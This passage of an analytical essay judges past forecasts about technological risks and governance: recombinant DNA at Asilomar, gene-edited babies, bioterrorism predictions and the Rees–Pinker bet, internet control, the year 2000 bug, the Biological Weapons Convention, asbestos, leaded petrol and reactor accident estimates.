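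The evidence on workplace safety is worse for regulators. The same article describes a study of six OSHA rules from the 1980s and 1990s, all of which prevented fewer deaths than OSHA had predicted. OSHA expected one rule on electrical work to prevent 97 of 235 deaths a year. The researchers put the starting figure at only 135, so preventing the same share, about 41%, would have saved roughly 55 lives a year. OSHA also expected a rule on scaffolding to prevent about 42 deaths a year, but yearly deaths fell by only four between 1996 and 2002.

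Cato's article concludes that agencies exaggerate benefits and understate costs. Harrington's results don't support the claim about costs, but they do show that regulators often expect a rule to remove more pollution than it does. People can therefore overestimate both what pollution control will cost and what it will achieve. They can also underestimate how long it will take. American officials once thought the country could meet its national air quality standards within a decade, but it still hadn't met them in 1999, almost thirty years after the Clean Air Act of 1970.

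There is strong evidence that governance was the main reason the ozone layer escaped the worst harm. CFCs were already in wide use, so the harm was not avoided because the technology arrived late, and the Antarctic hole showed that scientists had underestimated the hazard in at least one respect. Luck also helped, since chemists might not have found good substitutes so quickly. Other rules cost less than forecast for more varied reasons. Better methods made some kinds of control easier than regulators expected, but the asbestos estimate rested on an overstated hazard, the sulphur programme happened to benefit from cheap rail freight, and the savings on coke ovens came largely from failed governance.

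## What was expected of gene technology, the internet and the year 2000 bug?

When regulators estimated the cost of controlling a pollutant, they knew what the substance was and roughly who emitted it. People who made forecasts about gene technology, the internet and the year 2000 computer bug knew much less. In 1974 nobody knew whether the bacteria that biologists were about to create would be dangerous. In 1996 few people could guess how most of the world would use the internet, and in 1998 nobody knew how many computers would fail when the century changed.

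### The pause on gene splicing

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford were preparing to join bacterial genes to those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. They planned to later put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later described the situation as a "pre-Hiroshima condition", because one of the viruses in use might turn out to cause cancer in people (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg consulted other scientists and put off the experiment.

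The worry had some basis. Around 1960, researchers discovered that some lots of polio vaccine contained SV40, a virus from the monkey kidney cells in which manufacturers had grown the vaccine. Researchers also handled viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier. Many molecular biologists had little training in handling dangerous microbes.

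In 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer described a method that made it much easier to join DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974, a committee chaired by Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues), asked for the pause to last until somebody had tried to evaluate the hazards. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that some scientists disagreed but all of them complied.

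About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume the paused experiments. They agreed to lift the pause and match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets, and others were biological, such as using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Three scientists who had won or would later win Nobel Prizes, including James Watson, voted against the organisers' document.

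In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the organisers, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), acknowledged that the hazards might prove smaller than they suspected. They recommended starting with strict rules and adjusting them as knowledge improved. They also thought that some experiments were too dangerous to do with the precautions then available. But they did not predict an epidemic, so people who treat Asilomar as a failed prophecy of doom are mistaken.

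In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began requiring the researchers it funded to follow guidelines based on these recommendations. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, describes about five years of angry dispute after the meeting. Politicians drafted bills to govern laboratory research, towns held hearings, and opponents asked courts to forbid the experiments. The 1976 guidelines lacked a clear procedure for revising them, so they were hard to relax at first, even as evidence of safety accumulated. The NIH relaxed them quickly in the early 1980s, and by 2015 they placed few constraints on research.

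### Did the rules work, or was the hazard small?

Nobody is known to have fallen ill from the organisms that the scientists at Asilomar feared. The rules do not seem to be the reason. If they had been preventing serious harm, accidents should have become more common after the NIH relaxed them and more laboratories did the work with fewer precautions. Companies were soon growing recombinant bacteria in large tanks to make insulin, and the feared diseases still did not appear.

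NIH researchers also tested the risk directly in the late 1970s. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, working in a high-security laboratory in case the result was dangerous. Mice that swallowed the living bacteria did not become infected, although the virus itself infects mice easily. A result for one virus in one host can't settle the question for all viruses and hosts, but the experiment was close to the one that had worried Pollack.

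MIRI (2015), summarising Grace's conclusions, calls the specific dangers "effectively nonexistent", though it cautions that nobody had independently checked the findings. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this in 1975. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued during the controversy that natural selection would work against the new organisms, and researchers already knew that mutant bacteria tended to be weak. But they did not yet know how often DNA moves between species in nature. Assessing the danger also required knowing how infectious diseases spread, and most of the scientists probably didn't. A seven-month pause was a fairly modest precaution for people who knew so little, so it was not necessarily a mistake even though the danger was small.

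The episode did improve governance in other ways. Grace reports that Berg and the geneticist George Church both regard better physical safety in labs as one of its most important results. Those precautions also protect people from natural microbes, which really are dangerous. The meeting plausibly averted legislation too, but whether that benefited the public depends on how good the legislation would have been.

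Asilomar is still the best evidence from biology that scientists can stop promising work voluntarily, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The field was small, leading researchers asked for the pause themselves, and funding agencies cooperated. The organisers deliberately excluded human genetic engineering and military uses, which some states pursued through secret biological weapons programmes. They also assumed that safety meant keeping organisms inside the laboratory. Marken points out in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that this approach doesn't fit engineered crops and other organisms meant for release.

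### The gene-edited babies

Human genetic engineering was subject to a weaker kind of rule, one without legal force. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared it irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society.

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited human embryos anyway, and that twin girls had been born. He had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to try to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The father had HIV, but fertility clinics already had a safe way to prevent him from passing it on, so the girls were exposed to the risks of editing for very little medical benefit. A third edited child was born the next year.

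Scientists around the world, including more than a hundred in China, condemned the experiment within days. The Chinese authorities stopped He's research, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. It found that he had practised medicine illegally and that his team had forged ethical review documents. China later made implanting edited human embryos a specific crime. In March 2019 Berg and seventeen other scientists and ethicists called for a worldwide moratorium on such births, but governments never agreed to one.

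The astronomer Martin Rees has long been pessimistic about rules of this kind. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article written with the psychologist Steven Pinker, Rees (2021) argues that regulations on biotechnology can't be enforced worldwide, any more than drug or tax laws can. He and Pinker warn that if something can be done, there is a risk that someone, somewhere, will do it. He Jiankui's experiment is an example. But the comparison with drug laws suggests that many others would follow, and in the next few years no other scientist was confirmed to have produced a child from an edited embryo. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he planned to, but Russia's health ministry called the idea premature.

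So the norm failed to prevent the first breach but may have prevented others. Its effect is hard to separate from that of a lack of demand. Few couples need gene editing to have a healthy child, since clinics can usually test embryos and choose one without the disease. Editing also sometimes causes unintended changes. These two factors would have kept births from edited embryos low even without a norm. Start-up companies in the United States announced research on embryo editing in 2025, so the restraint may not last.

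The larger fear was that rich parents would pay to make their children more intelligent. Rees and Pinker recall that in the 1990s many commentators worried about parents inserting a gene for intelligence. But thousands of genes turned out to affect intelligence, each by a tiny amount, and altering them might also raise the risk of cancer or epilepsy. Such designer babies haven't arrived, mainly because the technology is much harder than the commentators thought.

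### A forecast of terrorism by 2013

Two forecasts of deliberate or accidental catastrophe had deadlines, so it should be possible to score them. The US Congress set up the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. Its December 2008 report, *World at Risk*, predicted that, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", terrorists were more likely than not to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The commission thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one.

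A chance of more than 50% over five years implies a yearly chance of at least 13%. That would be alarming for attacks that kill thousands, but the commission's wording also covered much less deadly ones. In his Senate testimony, *Statement of Senator Bob Graham*, Graham counted chemical and radiological weapons as well as nuclear and biological ones. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, commission member Henry Sokolski objected that the forecast relied on a government estimate under which a single letter bomb that killed one or several people could count.

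The verdict depends on which attacks count:

| What counts as an attack | Did it happen by the end of 2013? |
|---|---|
| Any use of a poison or germ, even if nobody is hurt | Yes: two Americans separately posted letters containing the poison ricin in 2013 |
| A chemical, biological or radiological attack by terrorists that kills many people | No |
| A nuclear attack by terrorists | No |

Most people who heard the forecast probably imagined something like the second or third row. Representative Jane Harman, who chaired a House subcommittee on terrorism risk, said it was "time to retire the fear card". The forecast fails the clairvoyance test that Tetlock and colleagues recommend, because the public understood it as a prediction of mass murder but two letter-writers would be enough to make it come true.

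The result also depended on the deadline. In August 2015 the Islamic State group used mustard gas in the Syrian town of Marea, according to a joint investigation by the United Nations and the world's chemical weapons inspectorate. The commission's forecast would have been correct if its deadline had been two years later, since most people do regard mustard gas as a weapon of mass destruction, though the attack killed very few people.

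The "unless" clause makes the forecast partly a warning, which wouldn't have been wrong if governments had acted decisively and prevented an attack. But the commission didn't think governments were acting decisively. The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated the forecast thirteen months later and gave the American government a failing grade for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. If the commission was right about that, governance is a poor explanation for the absence of a deadly attack. More likely explanations are that few terrorists want such weapons and even fewer can make them work, or that the world was lucky.

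### The bet on a biological disaster

In 2002 Rees made a bolder prediction on Long Bets, a website for public wagers. He offered to bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Casualties included people who needed hospital treatment as well as those who died. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, with $400 at stake for charity.

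Their disagreement was partly about governance. The science writer Matt Ridley quotes Rees's original argument that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. Even if every country had effective rules on paper, Rees saw as little chance of enforcing them as of enforcing the drug laws. Pinker relied on base rates, noting that no such catastrophe had ever happened and that the deadliest successful bioterrorist attack in America, the anthrax letters of 2001, had killed five people. He also argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those who do have the skill and discipline to engineer a deadly germ.

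Covid-19 caused well over a million casualties in six months. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depended on whether the virus had jumped to humans from an animal or escaped from research in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees agreed to wait because they thought a laboratory accident was still possible.

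In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win their bet if, by the end of 2024, at least two public health agencies from a list of eleven had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. They took this rule from a Metaculus question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). None of the agencies had stated this by the deadline, so the question resolved as "No" and Pinker won.

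The rule was clear, but it measured what health agencies were willing to say rather than where the virus came from. Ridley complained beforehand that most of the eleven were very unlikely to take any position. The intelligence agencies that favoured a laboratory accident weren't on the list. Shortly before winning, Pinker told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards one. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) accepted that his victory did not resolve the scientific question.

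Experts and officials still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. In June 2025 the World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) published the conclusions of an advisory group of 27 scientists, who found that the weight of available evidence suggests an animal origin. WHO added that all hypotheses must remain open, because China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences or information about safety conditions in the Wuhan laboratories. Twenty-three members of the group wrote in *COVID's origins*, published in Nature, that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

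American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes a January 2025 memorandum that the campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. The CIA had joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in favouring a laboratory accident, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin. The CIA had low confidence in its judgement, and news reports said its change of view was not due to new intelligence. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency's incoming director, John Ratcliffe, had already called a laboratory leak the only theory supported by science.

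US intelligence agencies had still reached no definitive conclusion about the origin of COVID-19 when the government released more documents in June 2026, according to Çebi Demir (2026), in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress*. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the established origin, but the agencies' evidence doesn't support that much certainty. *Open Thread 446*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that forecasters with good records favoured a natural origin in a new poll at about the same rate as two years earlier. The blogger had won $250,000 by betting on that result, so he wasn't neutral, but his opponents had agreed to the terms.

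A forecast can still be judged when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose one forecaster in 2017 gave Rees's disaster a 50% chance and another gave it 10%. The first gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happened. The second gets 0.01 if the virus came from an animal and 0.81 if it came from a laboratory. If *q* is the probability of a laboratory origin, the second forecaster's expected score is

0.01 × (1 − *q*) + 0.81 × *q* = 0.01 + 0.8*q*.

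That equals 0.25 when *q* is 0.3, so someone who thinks a laboratory origin is more than 30% likely should expect the gloomier forecaster to have done better. If *q* is 0.6, Pinker's own figure, the forecaster who said 10% has an expected score of 0.49, which is very poor.

Even proof of a leak from the Wuhan institute would support only part of what Rees said about governance, because he worried most about lone individuals whom no government could police. The institute was a state laboratory, so an accident there would have been a failure to supervise a place the authorities knew about and funded. Governments have found even that kind of supervision difficult. After scientists made the H5N1 influenza virus more transmissible in 2011, the United States stopped funding such experiments in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017.

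### Could governments control the internet?

Forecasters who underestimate governance usually expect bad results. Many early writers on the internet also expected governments to fail to control it, but were delighted by the prospect.

John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist and a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" in February 1996. He told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty online and no methods of enforcement that users had reason to fear. He was partly protesting a law the United States had just passed against indecent material online. The Supreme Court struck down the main parts of that law the next year because they violated free speech, not because the government had no way to enforce them.

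President Bill Clinton made a more specific prediction in a speech in Washington in March 2000. He said that China's attempt to crack down on the internet was "like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall". He was trying to persuade Congress to approve normal trade with China, and one of his main arguments was the hope that trade and technology would make the country freer. He therefore had a reason to sound confident, just as McNamara and Kennedy had reasons to sound worried about the bomb.

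The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu explained in their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?* why such predictions were wrong. Barlow had pictured users as minds without bodies, out of reach of the police. But users' data travels through cables, and users depend on internet providers, search engines and banks with offices and staff in particular countries. A government doesn't need to catch every user if it can threaten these companies.

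One of their main examples is a French case against Yahoo. In 2000 a Paris court ordered the American company to stop people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia, which French law forbids. Yahoo said this was technically impossible. The judge asked three experts, who estimated that the company could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses, and nearly 90% if it also asked them their nationality. Yahoo, which had assets in France that a court could seize, removed most of the items in early 2001.

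The blocking would not have been perfect, and Goldsmith and Wu argue that it didn't have to be. Laws against theft are worth having even though people still steal. A control that makes forbidden material slow and inconvenient to reach will deter most people, even if a determined minority gets around it. Barlow and Clinton seem to have assumed that a government would have little effect unless it could stop everyone.

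China built the internet controls that Clinton thought impossible. It blocks Google, Facebook and Wikipedia, requires users to register under their real names, and punishes Chinese companies that fail to remove forbidden posts. Some people get past the blocks with private networks that disguise their traffic, but most use the Chinese services that the government supervises. Elsewhere, governments have cut connections altogether. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024.

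Democracies also control the internet. The European Union can fine large platforms up to 6% of their worldwide revenue under its Digital Services Act, and in December 2025 Australia began requiring social media companies to keep out children under 16. Governments can impose these newer rules, but how well the rules reduce harm is much less certain.

Barlow was right about some things. The United States tried in the 1990s to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, but largely gave up in 2000. Piracy and online fraud are still common. Governments have had the most success where a few large companies control access to what users want, and the least where anyone can copy a program and run it at home.

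The case also shows that being able to control a technology is different from using that control well. The same filters can block fraud or criticism of the government. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading rumours after he warned colleagues online about a new disease, which turned out to be Covid-19. China's control of the internet was much stronger than Clinton expected, but a forecaster who had predicted this would have been wrong to call it good news, because it made it harder for people to learn of a danger.

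### The year 2000 bug

Early programmers saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits. A program that did this might read "00" as 1900, and then miscalculate someone's age or reject a payment. Some systems failed before 2000. In the mid-1990s, the tills at a grocery shop in Michigan crashed repeatedly when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

In September 1993 the Canadian computer consultant Peter de Jager warned in a *Computerworld* article titled "Doomsday 2000" that most companies were ignoring the year 2000 bug. Over the next few years, the research firm Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. By 1998 the economist Edward Yardeni had put the chance of a severe global recession at 70%, because he thought many organisations would not finish their repairs in time.

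Yardeni deserves credit for giving a probability. The world economy grew by more than 4% in 2000, so his Brier score is 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 he would have got by forecasting 50%. His forecast also took repairs into account, so it was a prediction rather than a warning. It is one of the clearest cases of a forecaster expecting that people would respond too slowly.

American businesses and governments spent about $100 billion on the year 2000 bug, according to a US Department of Commerce estimate from late 1999. President Clinton appointed an official to coordinate the work, and Congress passed a law in 1998 that let companies share information about faults with less fear of lawsuits. In 1999, national coordinators used World Bank money to set up an international centre for exchanging advice.

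The date change caused only scattered failures. An American spy satellite system lost data for several days, and some monitoring equipment at Japanese nuclear power stations stopped working. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them received the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. That error did serious harm, but nothing happened on the scale that Yardeni or de Jager had feared.

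People have drawn opposite lessons from the year 2000 bug. Schubert lists it as a disaster that people averted, while Pinker cited it during his bet with Rees as one of many doomsday predictions that proved false. Who is right depends on whether the programmers' work prevented the harm or there wasn't much harm to prevent.

The best evidence for Pinker's reading comes from comparing countries. Observers in 1999 thought that Italy, Russia and Ukraine had done far less to prepare than the United States or Britain, and the US State Department let many of its staff leave Russia and Ukraine before the new year. None of the three countries suffered serious disruption. Schools and small businesses that had prepared little also had few problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money had been wasted, and that for many systems it would have been cheaper to wait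 and fix whatever broke.

This comparison is a useful way to find cases where people did not act, but there are several objections to it. Countries that prepared less also tended to depend less on computers, and had fewer of the old custom-built programs that were hardest to repair. Many of them started late and worked quickly in the last few months. They also benefited from work done elsewhere. For example, an Italian bank that bought the latest version of an American program got the repair with it.

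This last objection could matter a lot. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 faulty systems, and the first repairs 950 while the second repairs 500. The second should then have ten times as many failures. But if new versions of foreign software repair another 400 of its systems, only 100 faults remain, and it should have just twice as many failures as the first. A difference that small would be easy to miss, particularly if officials and companies didn't report embarrassing faults.

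The objections weaken the comparison, but foreign software updates can't explain why schools and small firms that kept their old computers had so little trouble. If unrepaired systems had been likely to set off the chain of failures that Yardeni feared, at least one of the poorly prepared countries should have experienced something like it. Most likely, large banks, telephone companies and government departments needed to make repairs, but much of the other spending bought little protection. Fear of lawsuits probably added to that spending, since companies paid for tests and paperwork partly to show that they had been careful.

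Of the four explanations, an overstated hazard best accounts for the absence of the diseases feared in 1974. The absence of designer babies is due mostly to the technology arriving late and partly to governance. For bioterrorism, it is unclear from the evidence whether the hazard was overstated or the world was lucky, and if Covid-19 came from a laboratory, the harm did occur and governance failed. For the year 2000 bug, governance and an overstated hazard both contributed, and luck mattered little because so many separate systems faced the same date. None of the four applies directly to the internet, because Barlow and Clinton predicted freedom from control rather than a harm, but they clearly underestimated what governments could do.

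## When did people expect too much of governance?

Barlow and Clinton expected too little of governments, but the diplomats who banned biological weapons in 1972, the officials behind Britain's first asbestos rules and the engineers who calculated the odds of a reactor meltdown all expected too much of governance, to different degrees. Overly optimistic forecasts are harder to find in the record than overly pessimistic ones, because officials who trust a new rule seldom write down the probability that it will fail.

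### A treaty without inspectors

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention* (Cross and Klotz, 2021) traces his decision partly to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. When Meselson visited the army's production plant, he asked his guide why the country made biological weapons and was told that they were much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a reason to stop, since a country that already had nuclear weapons gained nothing by showing everyone else a cheap way to kill on the same scale.

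Britain had proposed a worldwide ban that July. Some governments wanted inspections, but in 1971 the Soviet Union said it would support the treaty only without them, and the United States and Britain agreed. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents for hostile purposes. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that the Baruch Plan would have removed.

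The American negotiators knew the treaty was weak. James Leonard, who led them, called it a "gentleman's agreement", and *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (Suresh, 2025) reports that the United States worried that a secret Soviet programme would go undetected. They went ahead largely because they thought biological weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons, in which case the Soviet Union would have no reason to cheat and the lack of inspectors would hardly matter. The treaty therefore depended on a mistaken forecast of what Soviet leaders wanted.

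The Soviet Union began a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated that any country has run. The Atlantic Council, an American research institute, estimates that around 60,000 people worked on it. Many of them worked at institutes whose official purpose was developing vaccines.

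In 1979 at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax after an accidental release from a military plant. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but couldn't prove it without access to the site, and some Western scientists, including Meselson, found the Soviet account plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city and showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip of land downwind of the plant.

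Inspectors might have found out in weeks whether Soviet laboratories were making biological weapons. Without them, analysts had to guess from a distance, and a laboratory that makes weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* describes analysts searching Soviet medical and biological publications for signs of military work. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge that American intelligence on the Soviet programme in the 1970s was meagre and often of dubious value.

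Western governments began to learn the scale of the programme in 1989, when one of its researchers, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. The United States and Britain protested to Moscow in May 1990. According to slides from CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, deputy foreign minister Viktor Karpov told the official who brought him the Soviet reply that "none of what is written here is true". President Boris Yeltsin renounced the programme in April 1992, and Russian officials briefly acknowledged it, but Russia later went back to denying that it had ever existed.

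Historians still don't know what the weapons were for. The Soviets may have been motivated partly by a belief that the Americans were cheating too. In the late 1960s, the US government had secretly fed Moscow false hints that it had a hidden biological weapons programme, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas call "a horrendous mistake". Without inspections, Soviet officials who believed those hints had no way to discover they were false.

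A government can also change its mind after it joins, as South Africa did. It ratified the treaty in 1975 and seemed to have no interest in such weapons. In 1977 one of its leading defence scientists wrote that biological warfare was "of no advantage to South Africa". But unrest had been growing since the Soweto uprising of 1976, and in 1981 the government started a programme that supplied poisons and germs to covert units for assassinations. The scientist was probably right that biological weapons offered no advantage on the battlefield, but his forecast failed because the government found another use for them.

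Attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention have failed repeatedly. EUNPDC's *The norm against biological weapons*, an online course from a network of European research institutes, lists a Swedish proposal that failed in 1980 and negotiations that ran from 1994 to 2001. Those negotiations produced a full draft, with investigations on request and visits to randomly selected sites. According to Cross and Klotz, the negotiators dropped the word "verification" and spoke of transparency instead, because peaceful and hostile biology use so much of the same equipment. The Bush administration pulled out in 2001, and the Obama administration didn't revive the draft. Governments set up another working group in 2022, but Suresh found that they still could not agree in 2025.

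Cross and Klotz nevertheless think the treaty succeeded. They cite research by Seth Carus, who found 15 countries with known biological weapons programmes between 1915 and 2015 and another eight with probable or possible ones. Most of the programmes were small and lasted only a few years. In 2020 the US State Department thought that only North Korea had an offensive programme, though since 2021 it has said that Russia has one too. By 2023 the treaty had 188 members.

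They credit the treaty with only part of this restraint. They argue that almost every government accepted the ban because it saw no military value in the weapons, and that a promise to give up something useless is easy to keep. The treaty also helped by giving Britain and the United States grounds to press Moscow and Pretoria once they had evidence. But for seventeen years it made almost no difference to the government that most wanted the weapons.

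### Asbestos and leaded petrol

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) examines fourteen well-known hazards and dates the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898, when British factory inspectors described how the dust harmed workers. In 1930 two government officials, the doctor E. R. A. Merewether and the engineer C. W. Price, reported that about a quarter of the asbestos workers they studied had scarred lungs. They expected energetic control of the dust to greatly reduce the disease within about a decade.

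The government issued rules the next year, but they covered only certain processes in asbestos factories and left out the builders and shipyard workers who used the product. The authorities brought just two prosecutions in the following 37 years. Merewether and Price had overestimated the response. They had also underestimated the hazard, because they didn't know that asbestos caused cancer. In 1999, Britain banned the last type of asbestos, 101 years after the first warning. Mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after exposure, still kills more than 2,000 people a year there. Other countries still mine more than a million tonnes of asbestos a year.

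American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and several refinery workers died of lead poisoning the next year. At a government conference in May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson correctly predicted that poisoning among the public would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the government recognised the danger.

The committee that the US Surgeon General appointed after the conference was more hopeful. It found no good reason to ban leaded petrol, but warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease and urged the government to keep studying the question. The government left that work to the industry, and for about forty years companies with a stake in lead paid for most of the research on its safety. The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Between the late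 1970s and about 1990, the average blood lead level of Americans fell by more than three-quarters. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

| | First clear public warning | First serious controls | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1931, poorly enforced | 1999 |
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1925 | 1970s | 1996 |

The delay over leaded petrol is better explained by the costs and benefits of a ban falling on different people. The Collingridge dilemma doesn't explain it, since Henderson spoke two years after the fuel went on sale, when switching to something else would still have been cheap. As the European Environment Agency points out, preventing harm usually has clear, early costs for particular firms, while the harm from doing nothing comes later and falls on scattered people. Children who lost a few points of intelligence to lead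 were unaware of it, while the companies knew how much money they would lose from a ban.

These histories show that governance can fail for decades, but not how often it does. The agency's 2001 volume covers only hazards that people were warned about and neglected. Its editors asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

### How many alarms were false?

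The agency returned to the question in its 2013 volume. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched for cases that critics had described as needless regulation and found 88. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and scientists later became at least 67% confident that it didn't exist. Their table gives a verdict on every case:

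| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 |
| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The critics had counted acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer as false alarms, but both were real. The four false alarms were all American. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at an army base, the government planned to vaccinate the whole population. It had vaccinated about 40 million people before it became clear there would be no epidemic, and the vaccine caused some deaths. The other three led to a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, slow approval of irradiated food, and extra planting of maize in 1971 to guard against losses from a crop disease that did far less damage than officials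 feared.

The sometimes-quoted figure of "four out of 88" isn't the rate of false alarms for regulations in general, because most of the 88 cases came from a handful of books and websites critical of regulation. Excluding the cases that are still uncertain, or that failed the definition for another reason, leaves 28 real risks and four false alarms, or one false alarm in eight. Some of the eleven alarms on which governments didn't act were also mistaken, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Hansen and Tickner were right to leave those out of a study of regulation, but a count of exaggerated hazards should include them.

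The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made a more serious objection in 2007 to an earlier version of the study. He argued that the researchers called many risks real when nobody had shown any harm. The table gives him some support. For example, it lists as real risks both traces of benzene in Perrier water and monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the US Food and Drug Administration regards as safe. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that such judgements are partly subjective, and they published all 88 verdicts so that others could repeat the exercise.

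Even if Cox were right about half of the 28, the critics' list would still contain many real dangers. That is good evidence against the idea that governments mostly regulate imaginary risks. But the study started from complaints about too much regulation, so it can't show how often governments regulate too little.

### How often do reactors melt down?

Forecasts of reactor accidents are easier to test because they were numerical. In 1975 a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen completed the Reactor Safety Study for the US government. The team listed the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's fuel, estimated the chance of each failure, and combined them. If a pump and its backup each fail once in every 100 times they are needed, and the failures are independent, both should fail together once in 10,000 times. But the failures are not independent if a single flood can disable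 both pumps.

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) counted three accidents that had damaged a reactor core, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The total is five if each of the three damaged reactors at Fukushima counts separately, but one tsunami caused all three failures.

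At the 1975 rate, 15,000 reactor-years should have produced 0.75 accidents. If accidents are independent, the chance of three or more is

1 − e^(−0.75) × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² ÷ 2) ≈ 0.04.

The world's reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years with no further accident of this kind, which raises the expected number of accidents to one and the chance of three or more to 8%. The observed rate is about one per 7,000 reactor-years, so the estimate was probably too low, perhaps by a factor of three. However, as Sornette's team says, drawing broad conclusions from so few accidents is risky. Later safety studies put the rate as high as one per 10,000 reactor-years, which implies two accidents so far and fits the record well.

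Defenders of the 1975 study reply that it covered only certain designs. Rasmussen's team had analysed two American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet type with no containment building, the strong shell meant to hold in radioactive material. The objection is fair, because without Chernobyl there have been two accidents where the study implied at most one, and the chance of two or more if the study was right is up to 26%. But the objection doesn't apply to Fukushima, whose damaged reactors were similar to one of the two that the team had analysed. They failed because the tsunami knocked out the power supply for several reactors at the same time, and safety assessments normally considered each reactor separately.

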